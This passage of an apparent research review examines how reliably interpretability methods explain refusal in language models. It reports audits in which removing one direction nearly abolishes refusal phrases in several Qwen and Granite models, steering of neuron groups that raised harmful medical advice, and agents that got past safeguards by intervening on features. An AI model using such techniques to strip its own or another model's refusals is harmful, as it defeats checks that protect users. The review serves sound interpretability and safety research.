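Comparing lists of edges is a poor substitute for testing transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction.

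Rai and colleagues group prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits, then find one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms. For refusal, researchers could find a circuit from fraud requests and measure its faithfulness on weapons requests, then find one from weapons requests and test it on fraud requests. If either circuit failed on the other topic, researchers would have to state in the summary which topics it covers.

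### Refusal after different kinds of training

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a comparison of training methods on Llama, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama, the most influential part changed from a head to MLPs. In each trained version of the models, they patched activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones. An effect of 1 means the patch moved the refusal margin all the way to its harmless value, and a negative effect means it strengthened refusal.

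The pattern differed in Gemma and Qwen:

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Example responses | Similar positive effects from all tested parts | MLPs in late layers support refusal |
| Examples with reasoning | Layer 37 MLP supports refusal (0.25), layer 39 MLP opposes it (−0.44) | Layer 31 MLP opposes refusal (−0.36) |
| Preferred and rejected responses | Similar positive effects from all tested parts | Layer 32 MLP supports refusal (0.48), strongest head has less effect (0.19) |

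A summary written for one version of Gemma or Qwen could therefore be wrong about a part's role in another version, even though both began with the same weights. The training objective may not be the only cause, because the number of prompts also differed. The first two methods used 20,000 prompts, while the third used 11,179 because it needed a rejected response for each prompt. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe the objective as the only difference.

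The rankings also vary in reliability. The researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts and checked how consistent the order of the parts was. In Gemma, the average rank correlation was 0.93 after training with reasoning, but 0.45 and 0.39 after the other two methods. When all parts have similar effects, small fluctuations can change which one ranks first.

This comparison of separately discovered lists of influential parts is weaker than a transfer test. A transfer test would be unusually easy here because all three versions of Llama started from the same weights, so head 25 in layer 30, for example, began as the same head in each. Researchers could take the circuit found in one version, ablate everything outside it in another version and measure how much refusal remained.

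### Why a long refusal is hard to score

Only one of the five studies in this section tested a safety behaviour, and it did not use the strictest tests:

| Study | Behaviour | What the circuit tests scored |
|---|---|---|
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | Python syntax and variable tracking | Choice between two next tokens |
| Gao and Gao | Labelling sentences from examples | Choice between two labels |
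| Li and Subramani | Arithmetic, logic, recall from the prompt and science questions | A short correct answer |
| Rai and colleagues | Arithmetic, recall from the prompt and repeated sequences | Correct answer against an alternative |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Refusal | Refusing against complying first token |

Grammar and recall tasks suit circuit research because a few tokens show whether the model is right. Researchers can run the model once, compare two logits and get a precise number even when the answer doesn't change. The SafeSeek experiments described earlier ran a refusal circuit alone and scored whole responses instead, but the circuit could have got a harmful-answer rate of 0% by producing gibberish.

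A refusal may be a hundred tokens long, and each token depends on the ones before it, so small errors can build up. If an isolated circuit produced the same token as the full model 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 100-token response exactly only 37% of the time. Many of the altered responses might still be refusals, so researchers have to judge their meaning instead of counting matching tokens.

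Scoring the first token avoids this problem but can miss the model's decision to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer the disguised bomb question and refused only in its second sentence. Models that reason before answering are even harder to score this way. After training with reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues' versions of Gemma and Qwen began their responses with a block of reasoning for both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers had to remove that block before they could identify which answers were refusals.

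Using a judge model doesn't automatically solve the problem either. After Gemma was trained on example responses, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 36% on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. LlamaGuard-3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, gave 0%. A safety classifier can't detect over-refusal because refusing a harmless request is safe.

A model's refusals can vary even between identical runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same version of Gemma twice on 256 harmless prompts, with the same settings and hardware and no random sampling of tokens. Eighteen responses (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. Researchers would have to measure how much refusals vary across several runs of the unaltered model before attributing a change of that size to a circuit.

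## What theory says an experiment can establish

Tests of a whole circuit score one circuit at a time, so they don't show whether a different circuit would also pass. If several would, a summary that names only one may describe the experiments accurately and still mislead readers about the model.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Their first example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

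They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading divides each neuron's activations into a low range and a high range, and names the gate that this division produces. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the dividing line is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. A reading is valid if every gate's value follows from the gates before it. The 85 circuits averaged 536 valid readings each.

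Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. They checked each match by changing a step in the algorithm, patching the corresponding neurons and comparing the outputs. Two different algorithms for XOR matched the same network perfectly, with 159 perfect matches in total, so patching did not show which algorithm the network used.

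As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that there were so many readings partly because the networks had so little behaviour to explain. A language model does far more than a logic gate, so it might have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

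### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, where the model must work out who receives the drink. They trained a mask to find one circuit, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. When they set everything outside either circuit to zero, the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 100% of prompts. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

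The two circuits may not operate side by side in the normal model. When the researchers removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. Perhaps the shared edges are essential, or perhaps each circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search covered about 32,500 edges, so it could also have assembled a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model never does. Chen, Jin and colleagues even found a circuit with three edges. They nevertheless think the model normally uses multiple mechanisms.

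Circuits with different parts may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test whether two circuits are. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were rarer when the model was confident of its answer, and the same may be true of circuits.

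### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply that an explanation needs only to support prediction and control. If removing either of two directions reduces over-refusal, a developer can use either one without knowing which is "the" refusal direction.

A faithful circuit summary can predict a model's normal behaviour without showing what would happen if part of the model were disabled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Let an output of 1 stand for refusal. If researchers set either part to zero and keep the other, the model refuses exactly when it did before. A alone and B alone are therefore both perfectly faithful circuits, and they are equally simple. A summary that names only A would correctly predict every refusal in the normal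 model, but an auditor who concluded from it that disabling A would disable refusal would be wrong.

Another experiment can separate the explanations. On a harmless prompt, where A and B are both 0, researchers force A to 1 in one run and B to 1 in another. The model refuses both times, which only the explanation with both parts predicts. In a large model, researchers may not know which intervention would separate the explanations. The paper recommends that they then report all the explanations that fit, which in this example means stating that either part is enough.

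### Testing a finding against a randomised network

A method can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit methods found plausible structure in networks with random weights. Its title refers to a similar result in a 2009 study, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

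It proposes to test each finding against a null model, a network that lacks the mechanism in question:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Apply the method to the trained model and record the score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Make $B$ null models, for example by giving the same architecture random weights.
4. Apply the whole method to each null model, including any search for the best layer or circuit, and record the scores.
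5. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores} \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If all 20 null models score lower than the trained model, $p$ is $1/21$, or just under 0.05. If three of 100 null models score at least as high as the trained model, $p$ is $4/101$, or about 0.04.

The paper applied this test to probes. In BERT, an early language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after a pass through random layers.

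The same could happen with refusal. A word such as "bomb" has its own vector before the first layer runs, so a probe might separate harmful from harmless prompts even in a network that has learned nothing about harm. Shuffling the labels, as Frank did, would not reveal this, because it tests whether the probe fits by chance. Probing a randomised network tests whether training added anything beyond what the words supply.

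Random weights are a much weaker control for interventions. A network with random weights can't write a refusal, so almost any effect on refusal in a trained model would be larger than the effect in the random network. The paper calls the comparison a low bar and lists stricter ones, such as randomising only some layers or using a partly trained version of the model.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

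For circuits, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests that stay within the trained model. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, researchers check whether the circuit or the full model scores higher. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time.
- **Independence.** Researchers remove the circuit and score what is left. If the circuit did all the work, the remaining scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
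- **Minimality.** Researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change. Removing a real edge should usually make more difference than this.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two that programmers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and two passed none. One of those two was the well-known GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John.

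A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against that. With few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.001 lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored much lower on half the prompts and slightly higher on the rest would pass.

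Shi and colleagues also describe more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones, for instance by checking whether it is more faithful than 90% of them. They conclude that the discovered circuits are far from random but not ideal. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference.

### The minimum cost of a claim

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many trials it takes to establish a claim. A trial is one intervention on the model and its outcome. They call a procedure a certificate if it can stop after any trial and assert the claim, and the probability that it asserts a false claim is at most $\alpha$, however long it runs.

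The cost depends on how hard it is to tell the real mechanism from one that would make the claim false. Let $\theta$ be the real mechanism and $\theta'$ any mechanism that falsifies the claim. In experiment $a$, the two give outcomes with probabilities $P_\theta^a$ and $P_{\theta'}^a$. The information distance is

$$D = \max_{w}\,\inf_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\right)$$

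where $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment $a$. In words, researchers choose the best mix of experiments, and $D$ is the average evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out. He, Wu and colleagues prove that a certificate sure to confirm a true claim needs at least this many trials on average:

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

To keep the error rate at 5%, the results must favour the claim by a factor of 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Each trial adds $D$ to the logarithm on average. If $D$ is 0.02, the experiment needs at least $3/0.02 = 150$ trials.

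Suppose researchers claim that patching a set of heads changes the answer on more than 90% of prompts. The nearest falsifying mechanism is one in which it works on exactly 90%, so $D$ depends on how far the true rate is above that:

| True success rate | $D$ | Minimum trials at $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95.4% | 0.020 | 150 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | 21,000 |

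Close to the threshold, halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive.

If a falsifying mechanism gives the same results in every experiment the researchers can run, $D$ is zero and no number of trials is enough. For example, on ordinary prompts, a model that refuses when part A or part B is 1 behaves exactly like one that uses A alone, so more of these prompts can't establish that B matters. Forcing B to 1 on a harmless prompt makes $D$ positive. In this case, non-uniqueness means the researchers have not yet run the experiment that separates the explanations.

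### One example or every alternative

"Some set of at most three heads is enough" is an existential claim, so one set that works proves it. Researchers can find that set by any method, provided they test it on new prompts. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how well the set works, not on how many other sets exist.

To show that no set smaller than three heads is enough, researchers have to rule out every individual head and every pair, so the minimum number of trials is the sum of the minimums for each. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs. When He, Wu and colleagues tested how it recalls capital cities, they needed 100 trials to certify that a set of three heads was enough, 800 to certify that no individual head was, and 114,148 to rule out all the pairs.

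That is still about two trials per pair. If a pair worked on at least 90% of prompts, it would fail twice in a row no more than 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to reject it. The large number of pairs doesn't increase the risk of a false certificate, because if the universal claim is false, at least one pair works, and a false certificate would require rejecting that pair too.

In these experiments, a set of heads is "enough" if patching its outputs at the last token makes the model prefer the other prompt's answer. The rest of the model keeps running, so this tests sufficiency by patching, not faithfulness. Three heads may carry the answer at the last position while many other parts compute it earlier.

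### What the audits of circuits found

Models that were equally good at a task often needed different numbers of heads. He, Wu and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate at choosing who receives an object. With a threshold of 90%, one head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the last run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set they found had five heads.

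The number also changed during training. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A circuit summary can therefore go out of date while the model's test scores stay the same.

Some of these changes in circuit size reflect only small changes in the model. For example, if the best head's success rate falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the circuit grows from one head to at least two. The fall to 29% is much too large to explain this way.

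The usual practice of estimating a success rate from a batch of prompts is unreliable when the true rate is near the threshold. In GPT-2 models, He, Wu and colleagues placed the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's rate, so the claim that a set reached it was false. Estimates from 100 prompts supported the false claim 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts 16% of the time. Luck alone can produce errors this often, since a set with a true rate of 89.5% will succeed on at least 91 of 100 prompts about 39% of the time. The certificates supported none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

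The researchers then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before running the live trials, they wrote down each claim and how many trials they expected it to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims about circuits, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each. The other three had true rates barely above their 98% threshold, and 200,000 trials each were not enough to certify them. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims.

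He, Wu and colleagues registered a claim only if a set had already cleared the threshold in a pilot with thousands of prompts, so the 220 successes don't suggest that 99% of published circuit claims are true. The certificates took only about 335,000 live trials, but the search and the pilots beforehand took about 8 million interventions on saved activations.

### The refusal audit

He, Wu and colleagues used the same procedure to test whether removing one direction stops a model from refusing, as Arditi and colleagues had reported. Their main claim was that there is at least one direction whose removal makes the model respond to more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing.

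The candidate directions were differences in means, computed from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions at every layer except the last and at the last five token positions. The researchers tried every candidate on 24 instructions, tested the best twelve on 100 more, and registered the best six. In each live trial, they drew one request at random from 572 harmful ones and removed a candidate direction at every layer and position. In a separate audit, they added a direction on harmless requests and counted the refusals it caused.

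They certified both claims in all five models that refused most harmful requests. They then measured the certified directions on all 572 harmful requests and on 1,000 harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | After removal | Trials | Harmless requests refused | After addition | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 64.7% | 1.4% | 200 | 7.5% | 94.5% | 886 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.6% | 0.2% | 120 | 6.9% | 97.9% | 120 |
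| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% | 0.5% | 192 | 0.9% | 98.0% | 328 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.3% | 0.0% | 120 | 1.8% | 99.5% | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 0.2% | 200 | 0.8% | 99.8% | 120 |

The removal claim took only 120 to 200 live trials because the best directions worked almost every time. For a direction that always works, the theoretical minimum with a 90% threshold is 28 trials. As with the circuits, the preparation took more work than the live trials. Each audit needed about 4,000 to 5,900 generated responses before the first live trial.

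The removal claim also counts requests that the model would have answered anyway. SmolLM2-360M refused only 6% of harmful requests with no intervention, so it already met the 90% threshold. The researchers certified the claim for this model too, in 120 trials, but they note that the result is not very informative and leave the model out of their main findings. For the five models in the table, the informative result is the drop in refusals.

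The biggest limitation is the definition of refusal. A response counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The audit therefore shows only that removing a direction makes these phrases disappear from the start of the response. It does not show whether the model gives harmful help, issues a warning, refuses in its second sentence or produces gibberish. The neuron ablation by Liu and colleagues, for example, produced many warnings and hardly any harmful help. He, Wu and colleagues stored only whether a phrase appeared, so nobody can rescore the responses without generating them again. Their statement that removing one direction "abolishes" refusals is stronger than this measurement supports.

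They also chose directions only by how well each one removed or produced the phrases. Without a filter like the one Arditi and colleagues used, a direction that broadly damaged the model could pass the removal test.

The certificate also does not show that the direction is unique. Proving that would require ruling out infinitely many other directions, and the experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that it isn't unique. The audit did not test which neurons write the direction or which heads read it.

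The method works with any outcome that is either a success or a failure, so instead of matching phrases, researchers could generate full responses and have a judge model decide whether each one gives harmful help. Each trial would take more compute, but the formula for the number of trials would be the same. The 5% error rate would still cover only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample of requests. If the judge often mistook a warning for harmful help, the certificate would include that error, and running more trials wouldn't correct it.

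## Writing the description and checking it against known answers

Researchers can show that a set of parts matters and still describe those parts wrongly. Experiments give results about numbered heads, neurons and features, which researchers then have to put into words. They usually label each part, group parts with similar labels, work out which groups influence which, and then state what the whole circuit does.

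Suppose a graph of one refusal contains three features that are active on "bomb", "grenade" and "explosive". A researcher merges them into a group called "explosives", sees strong edges from it to a "harmful request" group, and writes that the model recognises explosives, classes the request as harmful and refuses. Each step can add an error. One of the three features might respond to "bomb" only in film reviews, or might make refusal less likely. The researcher might have ignored many weaker edges. The written description also covers the model in general, although the graph covers only one prompt.

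The work is also slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that each graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Several teams have therefore given the labelling and grouping to language models, which makes checking the resulting text more urgent.

### Scoring a description by what it predicts

The usual automatic check comes from 2023 work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. One language model, the explainer, receives texts with the tokens that most activate a neuron highlighted, and writes a description of the neuron. A second model, the simulator, receives only that description and the plain texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect.

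For example, a hypothetical neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 8 on the six words of "How do I build a bomb". The explainer describes it as "active on words for weapons", and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation is 0.97, although the simulator missed the weak response to "build".

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) extended this scheme from single neurons to whole circuits. It traces a circuit of MLP neurons, groups the neurons, and writes and scores a description of each group. It also changes what the explainer describes, because a list of texts on which a neuron is most active shows where the neuron responds, but not which earlier words caused the response or how the neuron affects the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a typical neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

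ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile with two halves. If $a$ is the neuron's activation and $x_i$ is the vector for input token $i$, the profile contains

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = a\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial a}$$

The input half estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. The output half estimates how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token. A neuron with an activation of 4 and slopes of 0.5 for "I" and −0.25 for "Sure" would contribute 2 to the logit of "I" and −1 to the logit of "Sure".

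To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input halves and of their output halves, sets any negative value to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give $2(0.9 \times 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45$. If the second similarity is −0.8, the result is 0, so two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions score 0. When the system sorted neurons from questions about state capitals into 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposed effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

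The explainer then writes one description of what activates each group and another of what the group promotes. A simulator scores both, and a third model shortens them to a label of a few words. Arora and colleagues compared the system's descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had assembled for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The average scores for input descriptions were almost equal (0.77 for the system and 0.78 for the expert), but for output descriptions the system scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The system's figures are for the best of 20 attempts at each description, chosen by the same score, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

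Removing groups mostly had the effects that their labels suggest. The model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. But in the question whose answer is Atlanta, also a southern capital, removing the same group lowered the probability of the correct answer to 26.6%, the opposite of what the label suggests. Removing several other groups left that probability at about 34%.

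### A good score for the wrong role

A simulator that predicts only activations can't detect this kind of error. Suppose neurons D and E have identical activations on every text. D's output vector raises the refusal margin, while E's lowers it because E helps the model write about weapons. The description "detects requests for weapons and triggers refusal" gets the same high score for both neurons, even though ablating E would make the model refuse more.

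ADAG's output score would expose the mistake about E, because E's contribution to refusing words is negative. The score can still miss other roles because ADAG's graphs, like those described earlier, leave out changes in where heads attend. Suppose neuron F affects the output only by making a later head attend to the word "bomb". Its measured contribution to every next token is zero, so the description "no effect on the answer" matches the measurements exactly, even though ablating F could stop the refusal.

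Arora and colleagues also studied a safety failure, in which Llama 3.1 8B gives harmful medical advice to a hurried user who has forgotten which pill to take. An earlier study had written 150 variants of the prompt, which succeeded between 0% and 88.5% of the time. ADAG traced circuits for the whole set and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then steered each group on the original prompt by multiplying its activations by 0 or 2, and had a judge model label 50 responses each time. Without steering, 28% of the responses gave harmful advice. These are the results for five groups, with the correlation between each group's attribution and the success rate across the variants:

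| Group's label | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | +0.56 | 28% | 66% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are the paper's main examples, and both behave as their correlations predict. The first responds to the word "pills" and steers the model towards safe answers, while the second responds to the user's complaint about "ridiculous" advice and steers the model away from them.

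The other three have labels that would mislead an auditor. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, even though the label sounds like a safeguard and the prompts on which the group contributed more tended to produce less harmful advice. Doubling the "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled the harmful share, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. The labels may describe the words these groups respond to and promote, but they don't describe the groups' effects on safety.

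The steering results are also uncertain. With 50 responses, the standard error of the unsteered rate is about 6 percentage points. For 10 of the 20 groups, removal and doubling both raised the rate of harmful advice. Either the unsteered rate was low by chance, or disturbing almost any group makes harmful advice more likely. Steering random sets of neurons of the same sizes would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper has no such control. Some of the harmful responses were also incoherent. Removing the "pills safety redirect" group made 88% of responses harmful and 21% incoherent, so at least 9% were both.

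### Testing labels by swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features with fixed rules and then test the labels by steering. For each question, a language model writes four or five related sentences, or probes, that mention the same concepts in different contexts. The system records where each feature is most active and assigns it one of four roles:

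- A dictionary feature is most active on the same word every time, such as "Texas".
- A concept feature is most active on several related words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the sentence.
- A "say X" feature, found in the later half of the network, is most active on a function word such as "is" or "the" near the word X, and seems to promote X.

When the researchers considered only the question about Dallas, one feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect the word "is". On the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", each time before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)". Every label follows from stated thresholds, so a researcher can trace why a feature received it. This is harder when a language model chooses the label.

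To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppress the groups named after one question's entities and amplify the groups named after another's. If the labels are right, a question about a city in Georgia should now produce "Austin". The researchers also ran the swaps with random features from the same layers, and with the features that had the most influence in the graph regardless of label. These are the shares of swaps that produced the intended answer:

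| Subject of the questions | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did better than both controls on every subject. In a separate comparison where the target was always "Austin", they succeeded when starting from 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for groups that people had labelled. The abstract of the workshop version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, states that the groups steer as predicted in all four subject areas, even though four in five swaps between painters failed.

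A successful swap also does not test the full description. For each pair of questions, the researchers tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups at several strengths, and counted the swap as a success if any of them worked. They made similar extra attempts with the random features, so the extra attempts do not explain the gap. However, some combinations include the features that promote the answer itself. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" can produce "Austin" even if the model never uses its "Texas" features to get there. Only swaps that change just the state's features test whether the answer depends on the intermediate step.

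### Letting a language model group the features

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop. They gave GPT-5 mini a description of each feature in a graph and asked it to form groups, place the remaining features and tidy the result. Processing a graph of about 80 nodes cost 3 to 6 cents, and one of about 585 cost 61 cents.

They compared GPT-5 mini's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a summary of a group and tried to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It was right 81% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups when the system considered the 50 most influential features, and 67% of the time for people's groups. This test favours GPT-5 mini, which had formed its groups from such descriptions. In the other test, the model had to identify which texts activated the group's features, and it scored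 82% for both kinds of group.

For 97 of 100 questions with an intermediate step, such as Texas in the question about Dallas, the system produced a group for that step. In two of the other three cases it missed relevant features, and in the third the graph contained no relevant features. Setting the intermediate group to zero generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely, so these groups affect the output.

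The score of 97 may partly reflect how easy the questions are for the labeller. GPT-5 mini sees the question and the model's three most likely answers, and it has instructions to keep intermediate reasoning steps. It could work out that the step between Dallas and Austin is Texas, then look for features that fit. In a harder test, researchers would delete the intermediate features from many graphs and check whether the system still reported the step. Only one of the 100 graphs lacked these features, and the system correctly found no group there.

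GPT-5 mini also does not use each feature's layer and position or the edges between features. It can therefore label and group features, but without evidence about the order of steps. This matters for refusal because a summary such as Model M's mostly describes that order. On arithmetic, where researchers already know more of the internal structure, GPT-5 mini's labels were too coarse to capture that structure.

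*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) does use the edges. The system is a team of language model agents that answers questions in plain English about a model, such as whether a prediction relies on irrelevant features, by following connections through an attribution graph. Tan and colleagues tested it on three safety-related tasks: finding irrelevant features that a probe depends on, extracting knowledge that a model had been trained to hide, and getting past a model's safeguards by intervening on its features. They report that on all three tasks it matched or beat specialised methods that don't use the graph.

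The hidden-knowledge task has a right answer that researchers can check. Getting past safeguards is weaker evidence that the agents understood the circuit, because an intervention can stop refusals for many reasons. An agent might steer neuron D, E's counterpart, see refusals disappear, and report a chain of steps that the model does not use.

### Transformers built from programs

Checking a whole description requires a model whose circuit researchers already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, creates such models by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers write the programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so given "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the two-layer transformer compiled from this program, an MLP in the first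 layer marks each "x", and a head in the second layer averages the marks.

Compiled weights look very different from ordinarily trained ones, so a method might work on Tracr's models and fail on normal ones. InterpBench addresses this by training new transformers to implement the compiled circuits. The training aligns parts of the new model with parts of the compiled one, so that swapping activations has matching effects in both. It also penalises any contribution from parts outside the circuit. The new weights and activations are closer to those of naturally trained models, but the program still determines the role of each part.

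In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues used InterpBench to test descriptions. They consulted the original program to write down the role of each of the 163 parts in 84 of its circuits, and gave each part one of five tags: indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner.

Their agent receives the circuit and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but not the program. It works on one part at a time, first writing and running code to inspect the part's activations or attention. Then it proposes a hypothesis about the part's role, designs and runs an intervention to test it, and decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If not, it tries again, up to three times. After finishing every part, it assigns the tags and describes the whole task.

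Two judge models compared the agent's text with the reference answers, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of their scores. For roles, a judge gave 0 for a wrong description, 1 for a partly correct one and 2 for a correct one, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. On a sample of 17 parts, the judges' scores agreed well with those of two people. The results depended on which language model ran the agent:

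| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role descriptions are closest to what a circuit summary needs, and they score lowest. The best average, 0.59, is only slightly above the 0.5 that a partly correct description gets.

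The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent might score 64% without running any experiment, compared with the best agent's 79%. The benchmark has 43 attention parts and 120 MLPs, and its tags comprise 43 aggregators and routers and 120 mappers, combiners and indicators. The matching totals suggest that the first group of tags belongs to the attention parts and the second to the MLPs. If so, tagging every attention part "aggregator" and every MLP "mapper" would be right for 104 of the 163 parts.

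The task descriptions are also a weak test of whether the agent understood the circuit, because the agent can often guess the task from the example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their procedure. It described the task correctly as often as their own agent did (77%), but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model.

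### Where the agents went wrong

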